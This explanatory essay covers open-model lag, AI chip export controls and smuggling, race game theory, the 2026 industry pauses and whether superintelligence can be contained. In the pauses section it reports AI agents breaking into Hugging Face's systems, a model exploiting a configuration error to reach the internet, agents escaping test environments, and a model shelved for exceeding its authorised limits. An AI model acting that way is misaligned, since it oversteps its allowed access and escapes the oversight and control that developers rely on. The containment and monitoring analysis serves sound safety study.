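| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The CAISI figures measure the time between the release of GLM-5.2 and the release of the closed model it roughly matched. A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, a gain that would take nearly seven months at the usual rate of 14 points a year.

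Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, found that public benchmarks understated the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The post acknowledges that private tests could exaggerate the lag if outside companies that run open-weight models degrade their performance. The true lag is therefore probably between four months and a year. It is unclear whether it is shrinking, since AISI found that it had fallen from between 6 and 10 months, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly.

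American law has limited influence over open-weight models because many of the most popular ones are Chinese. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers that use language models. In papers that used a single model family, Chinese families made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use. OpenAI's open-weight family appeared in 0.7 per cent of papers. If the United States banned the publication of weights, researchers, and presumably criminals, could still download Chinese models.

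### Why the leading developers stay ahead

Better algorithms also help the companies that already lead. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish between an access effect, where more people can reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where everyone gets more from the computing power they have. The developers with the most computing power will usually discover new capabilities first.

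If efficiency triples each year and the leaders also use five times as much computing power each year, their effective computing power grows 15-fold a year. After three years, a small developer could train today's leading model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but the leaders would be using the equivalent of 3,375 times today's largest training run. This lead helps only if defenders can use it to find dangers and prepare defences before others catch up. It helps little against a capability that is dangerous no matter what tools defenders have.

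The leaders' other advantage is hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

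This concentration makes chips the best choke point for AI, but the computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Regulators therefore have more and more hardware to track. Meanwhile, any given AI capability takes less hardware to achieve over time.

### What American export controls have achieved

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has changed its policy several times since, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describe.

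| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Extends the controls to more chips |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covers some model weights |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China |
| May 2025 | Announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Lifts the H20 restrictions |
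| January 2026 | Allows sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese companies, with a 25 per cent charge |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

The decision on the H200 reflected a dispute about the purpose of the controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials came to think that selling China older chips might slow its efforts to develop its own. Chinese regulators seem to have thought so too, since they withheld approval for large-scale imports in order to reduce China's dependence on American technology. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China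 despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's total computing power. The estimate's 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first started with alleged cases of diverted chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by how many chips each sold. Their central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. This similarity is reassuring, but both calculations depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect between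 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling, and two cases, neither proven in court, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion.

Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

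Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rules banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Data centres in Southeast Asia then bought large numbers of chips to serve Chinese customers. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, reports that one Singaporean company, Megaspeed, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) notes that Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting chips to China.

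A study from November 2026 indicates that Chinese developers have used chips they can't legally import. Training starts from random numbers, and how a program generates them depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132, and its newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. The research group Unemployment Labs reconstructed these starting values from published weights and found that those of six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips. *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the match disappeared when the researchers changed the number of cores.

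The study can't show whether anyone broke the law. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the study's caveat that the patterns "do not establish where the chips were located", and the companies may have rented the chips abroad. But in July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot AI of obtaining servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

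The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end large-scale renting. Exporters now need a licence for chips if they know a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It is too recent for anyone to know whether it works.

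This limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 750 H100 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then three years from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in about five months. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, they would need 18 days.

The controls have probably limited how much computing power Chinese companies have, but they have not kept advanced capabilities out of China for long. The leading developers apparently use Blackwell chips, which suggests that they still depend on American technology. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), whose published documents record training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yet the best Chinese open-weight models are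 only months behind. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, and frequent policy changes make their effect even harder to estimate.

### When to act and how much containment is enough

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology when it is new but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, the technology is so much a part of society that changing it is slow and expensive. By this reasoning, early AI rules may target the wrong dangers. Later rules have to contend with large investments and with published model weights that nobody can recall.

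Collingridge's dilemma doesn't always hold. Scientists warned about mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone could make them, and governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer after whole industries had come to rely on them. Developers also release AI in generations, so regulators can learn from one model before the next appears, though this doesn't help with irreversible decisions. Collingridge himself recommended choosing options that are easy to correct. For AI, this favours offering a new model through a company's own servers for some time before publishing its weights.

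Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about how much containment a society needs. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless societies become much better at policing individuals and cooperating globally.

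Even containment that stops 99 per cent of people from using a technology could be inadequate if a single misuse can cause mass destruction. Suppose that 10 million people have access to such a technology, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of using it that way. The chance of at least one attack is then about 63 per cent a year. Removing access for 99 per cent of these people would reduce that to 1 per cent a year, but the chance over 50 years would still be 39 per cent. The same containment would be a great success if each misuse harmed only a few people.

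The main objection is that the remedy could be as dangerous as the technology. To stop nearly every individual, a government would have to watch almost everyone, and rulers with that power could make a tyranny permanent. Bostrom acknowledges this risk and doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true. The objection to chip controls is weaker, because governments can track large data centres without watching the whole population. But as training gets cheaper, chip controls would have to cover smaller computers and more of their owners.

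## Whether the development of more capable AI can be slowed or stopped

Limits on who can use AI don't stop developers from building more capable systems. Many of the people who build these systems would like the option of slowing down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They said that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

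### Two games with different outcomes

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to slow down or race. To use illustrative numbers, if both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. If either races, there is also a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so the expected payoffs are multiplied by 1 − p.

If p is 20 per cent, the expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

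| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0.8, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0.8 | 1.6, 1.6 |

If B slows down, A gets more by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A still gets more by racing (1.6 instead of 0.8). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1.6, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a matrix of this kind to set out the case for racing before disputing it.

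Raising p to 60 per cent changes the game.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0.4, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8 |

If B slows down, A now does better by slowing down too, because winning is worth less than avoiding the disaster, but A still does better by racing if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both slow down and one in which both race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to have this structure, which it calls a trust dilemma.

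The switch happens at p = 40 per cent, where racing against a slow rival is worth 5 × 0.6 = 3, the same as slowing down together. Below that level, the argument for inevitability holds unless someone changes the payoffs, for example by fining a developer more than it gains from racing. Above it, the outcome depends on whether each developer trusts the other to slow down. At p = 60 per cent, A should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 29 per cent chance that B will. Inspections that show each side what the other is doing could therefore be enough to get both to slow down in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

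But developers act on their own estimates of the risk, which may differ, so one optimistic developer can start a race that all the others fear. If developer A puts the risk at 20 per cent, it will race whatever developer B does. B will then race too, even though it puts the risk at 60 per cent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when coming second is bad enough, rivals may race however large the possible catastrophe is. In the tables, for example, once B is racing, a higher p lowers the payoffs from both of A's options by the same proportion, so racing remains twice as good as slowing down. The danger gives A a reason to hold back only if A thinks B might also hold back.

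Company leaders' statements don't show which game they are in, because in both games each developer gains when its rival slows down. It is also uncertain whether states are racing for superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington appears to be promoting that idea so far. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

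### How a close race affects safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety developers would give up in order to win. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so a team's score is

score = c − s

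and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does, where e measures the enmity between teams. After a disaster every team gets 0, which, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, assumes that the disaster harms all of them equally.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Staying behind would give it s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses exactly that much safety, or full safety if Δ is larger than e, and the risk of disaster is

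1 − Δ/e

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the risk is 70 per cent. If the teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), it falls to 40 per cent. The next table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity e | Risk if capabilities are unknown | Risk if everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

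More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the risk also rises when teams know more about each other's progress. Teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

The percentages depend on simple assumptions and are weak evidence about real AI companies, but in the model, a leader that slows down alone can increase the risk. If a cautious leader pauses and its lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, the risk at e = 1 rises from 70 to 80 per cent. If every team agreed to pause, the lead would stay the same. The model doesn't include such an agreement, or inspectors who check how safely each team works, so its result about information isn't evidence against inspections.

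### Grace's argument and the replies to it

In 2022 most people who feared that AI could cause human extinction were working on making it safe. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thought they had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) pointed out that they were eager to make enormous efforts to solve enormous technical problems, yet treated the difficulty of coordination as a reason to give up. It was far from obvious to her that it was much harder to slow AI than to design a safe version of a machine that could take over the world, and to do so before anyone built a dangerous one.

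One objection to slowing AI development is that it helps less careful developers, because the people who worry most about risk will be the ones who stop. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, answered that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. This amounts to treating the race as a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the others do too. Her answer will persuade only people who think the danger is high, and it doesn't help a careful developer whose rivals have already decided to race.

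Another reply is that developers could make a large jump when a pause ends, because chip production and algorithms may continue to improve during it. Leading developers increase their training computation about fivefold a year. If they caught up with that trend after a two-year pause, their first new model would use about 25 times as much computation as their last. Without the pause, they would have reached that level by the same time, but they would also have built an intermediate model and learned from its failures. A pause would probably reduce investment in chips, since companies buy them in the hope of selling better models, and this would make the jump smaller.

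A pause would also delay AI's benefits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 6 million more deaths, or about 0.075 per cent of the world's population. Someone who counts only the lives of people alive today should accept that delay if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. People who consider extinction that unlikely, or who doubt that extra time would make AI safer, have a good reason to oppose a pause.

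Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, questions what researchers would have done with the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do behave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an additional year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His objection is stronger for laboratory research than for diplomacy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), based on games in which people played companies and governments, concludes that the best outcomes require years of building trust, which governments could have started in 2023, followed by agreements with rigorous verification.

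### From an open letter to a draft treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and four months later Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

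The institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and controllably, and there was strong public support. The ban would end when these conditions were met, not after six months, and would leave most existing uses of AI alone. But the statement was only a few lines long and did not explain how anyone would recognise work on superintelligence or stop it.

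A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty to answer those questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its limits depend on the number of operations used in training.

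| Training operations | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if declared and monitored |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban would cover the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and probably every leading model since GPT-4. People could continue to use existing models.

Verification would start with chips. Countries would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check how it was used. They would track new chips from the factory onwards. Intelligence agencies and whistle-blowers would help find undeclared sites. Members could act against countries outside the agreement that continued to develop more capable AI.

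The limit of 16 chips is low because it follows from the limit on training. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 67 days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make such training more efficient. This ban is probably its weakest part, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell whether a few mathematicians are working on a forbidden idea. The draft argues that it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but concedes that the political will does not exist.

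A more modest scheme would have companies stop only when they find a specific danger. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer pause certain work whenever one of its models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer would then notify the others, which would pause related work until adequate safeguards were in place.

### The pauses of 2026

In February Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A player in either game reasons the same way once it expects its rival to race.

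In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI responded in August by pausing some of its training, and more pauses followed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources into safety.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks |
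| OpenAI, September | Further training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next leading model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its closed test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review, and said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them. The Tribune's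 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

OpenAI's pause was close to what Alaga and Schuett had proposed, except that no other company had to stop. OpenAI later complained about this in *People must remain in control of the future*, saying that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

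Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a finished product is better evidence of restraint than briefly pausing training, because the company loses more. The decision did not end the Astra line, however, and Epoch AI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

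Anthropic's delay is different because no accident prompted it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) announced that initial training of the next model would move from November to January so that staff could improve its security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that the delay may be extended. During each new leading model's first 14 days, Anthropic also bars it from helping to develop its successors, except in safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

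Other companies kept developing AI. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's essay.

### What Amodei and OpenAI want from governments

Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September, proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States seek verifiable cooperation with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But the blogger thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they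 promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

In the second essay, Amodei asks Congress for binding rules on leading developers, including independent audits and a regulator that can block dangerous models. His most specific proposal is to extend Anthropic's 14-day wait to between 60 and 90 days and make it compulsory. Even if training took no time, with a 90-day wait a new model could help build the next at most four times a year, compared with 26 times with a 14-day wait. According to Ord's argument about delays, a compulsory wait would rule out a mathematical singularity but not very fast growth.

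OpenAI proposed on the same day that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Neither company is asking for a general halt. Amodei calls one "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. If they did, the argument about authoritarian states would no longer apply, and Amodei would have to rely on his other two reasons.

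David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and smaller ones can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei would apply the rules only to leading developers, which answers part of the objection. Large companies could still gain if they helped write the rules, which is a reason to examine the details.

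### The White House accord and talks with China

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump has refused to slow AI down. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. By early December Congress had passed none of the rules Amodei wanted.

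Trump has been more willing to talk to China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would begin regular discussions by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods of testing models before release and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

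None of this limits how capable AI may become. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes the Shenzhen meeting as friendly but without a major breakthrough, and the dispute over chips continues. Still, a channel for reporting incidents and a shared testing method would help in a stag hunt, because both give each side information about the other, though they would do little in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

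### From a pause of weeks to a lasting halt

The pauses are good evidence against the claim that competition always prevents a leading company from slowing down. OpenAI stopped valuable work twice, and Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after becoming a listed company with shareholders to satisfy. But the pauses set the companies back much less than a lasting halt would. METR's time horizon doubles about every 129 days, so 11 days is a twelfth of a doubling and six weeks is a third. A company that falls this far behind can hope to catch up, particularly if it keeps its staff and chips and continues smaller experiments. If it stopped alone for two years, it would be more than five doublings behind.

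OpenAI also had a clear condition for resuming, which was to repair particular faults in its own systems, and it decided for itself when it had done so. Under the 2025 statement, developers would have to wait for a scientific consensus that might take decades, and they would need to know that nobody else had resumed in the meantime.

If one company pauses, AI as a whole is delayed only until its closest rival catches up. If the company would reach some capability in June and its rival in August, a six-month pause delays the capability by only two months. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are at most a few months apart, and that Chinese developers are rarely more than six to twelve months behind them. On his figures, even a permanent halt by every American company would delay the next advance by a year or less if Chinese developers kept up their pace. The delay could be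 longer if Chinese developers depend on American chips and on copying American models, but a lasting halt would still need China's agreement.

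## Whether mathematics shows that a superintelligent system cannot be contained

Slowing AI development would be less urgent if developers could reliably confine whatever they built. Confinement means keeping a particular AI system from affecting the world except in permitted ways. This differs from limiting who has a technology, which is mainly what Suleyman meant by containment in *The Coming Wave*. A developer could confine its own system perfectly while a careless rival released a similar one, and a company with the only copy of a system could still fail to control it.

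In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that total confinement is impossible in principle. They imagine that experts have locked a superintelligent system in a perfect box and are testing it to decide whether to let it out. They argue that no test could guarantee a correct decision, because of a theorem about computer programs that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

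### The halting problem

A program halts if it finishes after a finite number of steps. A program that adds two numbers halts, and one that prints the same word forever doesn't. Other programs are much harder to classify. Suppose one checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that there is no such number, so the program halts only if the conjecture is false. Mathematicians have tried to settle it since 1742. Running the program can't show that it will never halt, because however long it has run, it might stop at the next step.

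The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the program will halt. Turing proved that no such procedure exists. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the idea with a librarian whose catalogue states whether each book will ever have a sequel. One author reads the entry for her own book and does the opposite, so the entry is wrong whatever it states.

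The proof that no procedure can solve the halting problem starts by assuming that one does, called H. A programmer can then write a program that applies H to the program's own text and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H's output is that the program will halt, it loops forever, and if the output is that it will loop forever, it halts. H is therefore wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no procedure answers every case correctly in finite time.

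### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem. Their proof has five steps:

1. Assume that a procedure called Harm always finishes and correctly answers whether any given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates and has no contact with the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out some harmful action.
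4. Apply Harm to the new program without running it. The new program causes harm only if T halts, so the answer also reveals whether T halts.
5. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm can't exist.

For example, if T is a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, Harm would have to settle the conjecture to return an answer.

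The proof is valid, but it isn't specific to superintelligence, since the new program can be a few lines long. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system can run any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. They conclude that no procedure can decide correctly in every case whether to let such a system act.

The Max Planck Society titled its press release about the work *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. That claim is broader than the theorem, which leaves open whether people could control a particular machine.

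### Refusing whatever nobody can prove safe

Alfonseca and colleagues define control very strictly. Their control procedure must allow every harmless program to run and block every harmful one. The table compares other rules that a gatekeeper could follow.

| Rule | Always reaches a decision | Never allows a harmful program | Never refuses a safe program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | Yes | Yes | No |
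| Allow everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Allow a program only if a time-limited search finds a proof of safety | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search without limit for a proof of safety or a case of harm | No | Yes | Yes |

The theorem means no rule can have "yes" in all three columns. The middle column matters most for safety, and three of the four rules have "yes" there. The third rule, a time-limited search for a proof, is the most useful because it also lets some programs run. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) proves that such a search always finishes and returns "yes" only when it has found a proof.

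However, the gatekeeper will refuse some safe programs, and no improvement in the rules can prevent this (*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, 2026). This is a serious loss only if the gatekeeper refuses every useful AI system, and the theorem gives no reason to think it would. Similarly, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that AI systems meeting its formal definitions of accuracy and trust can't solve certain problems that people can solve with provable correctness. So a guarantee may require giving up some ability, but the proof doesn't show that the lost ability would matter in practice.

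### Particular programs and all programs

A developer needs to find only one program that is both useful and safe, not to classify every possible program. *Design implement and verify*, a LessWrong discussion, illustrates this with a program for adding two numbers *a* and *b*. It first runs some other program *T* for *a* steps. If *T* has halted by then, it returns *a* + *b* − 1, and otherwise it returns *a* + *b*. It therefore adds correctly for all inputs only if *T* never halts, so no procedure can identify all the programs that add correctly. Engineers can still build calculators without trouble because they write simple addition programs that they can check.

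*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, compares the question of containment with proofs in mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have likewise proved that particular programs, including an operating system, meet their specifications.

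Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think a superintelligent system would need to be far less restricted to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER answers that these problems aren't arbitrary, so solving them doesn't require a system that runs arbitrary programs. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also carry out any program, but people choose which calculations to do for reasons others can often understand.

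CSER's answer is logically convincing. Even if a machine can run arbitrary programs, some questions about its behavior remain decidable. If its only output is a display limited to a digit from 0 to 9, the display guarantees that it will never show a letter, whatever it calculates. But a system that could only show digits would be of little use against an epidemic, and such guarantees become harder to give as a system gains more ways to act.

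### Finite computers and busy beavers

The proof that the halting problem is undecidable also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. Whether it halts is therefore decidable in principle by waiting long enough, but the wait is impractical for real machines. With 300 bits it could be 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, and a phone has billions of bits.

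Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers" to show how quickly it becomes difficult to tell whether a program will halt. A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer, and a busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before halting among all those with the same number of internal states. The best five-state machine then known wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. Researchers believed that about 40 others would never halt but had not been able to prove it. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that checking a superintelligent system must be harder still.

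In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining five-state machines and confirmed that the old record holder was the winner. But working out whether some six-state machines ever halt resembles famous unsolved problems in number theory. This supports the claim that even tiny programs can be extremely hard to analyse. However, busy beaver researchers deliberately search for the most awkward machines of a given size, while a careful developer would look for designs that are easy to check.

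### Machines designed to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI system will always behave as intended. They conclude that developers should build the guarantee into a system's design, by starting with components proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. They also want every system to be designed so that it always halts.

A basic neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. For a 64-bit input, such as an 8 × 8 black-and-white image, this would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. A page of text has thousands of bits, so testing every possible page is infeasible.

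Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each output as it appears. A "judge" program approves the output or replaces it with a harmless default. This works for any system that is certain to produce an output, however complicated it is inside. But the check stops harmful outputs only if the judge identifies them correctly, and they concede that defining such a judge is the main difficulty. To judge a design for a new molecule, for instance, the program would have to determine what the molecule does in the body.

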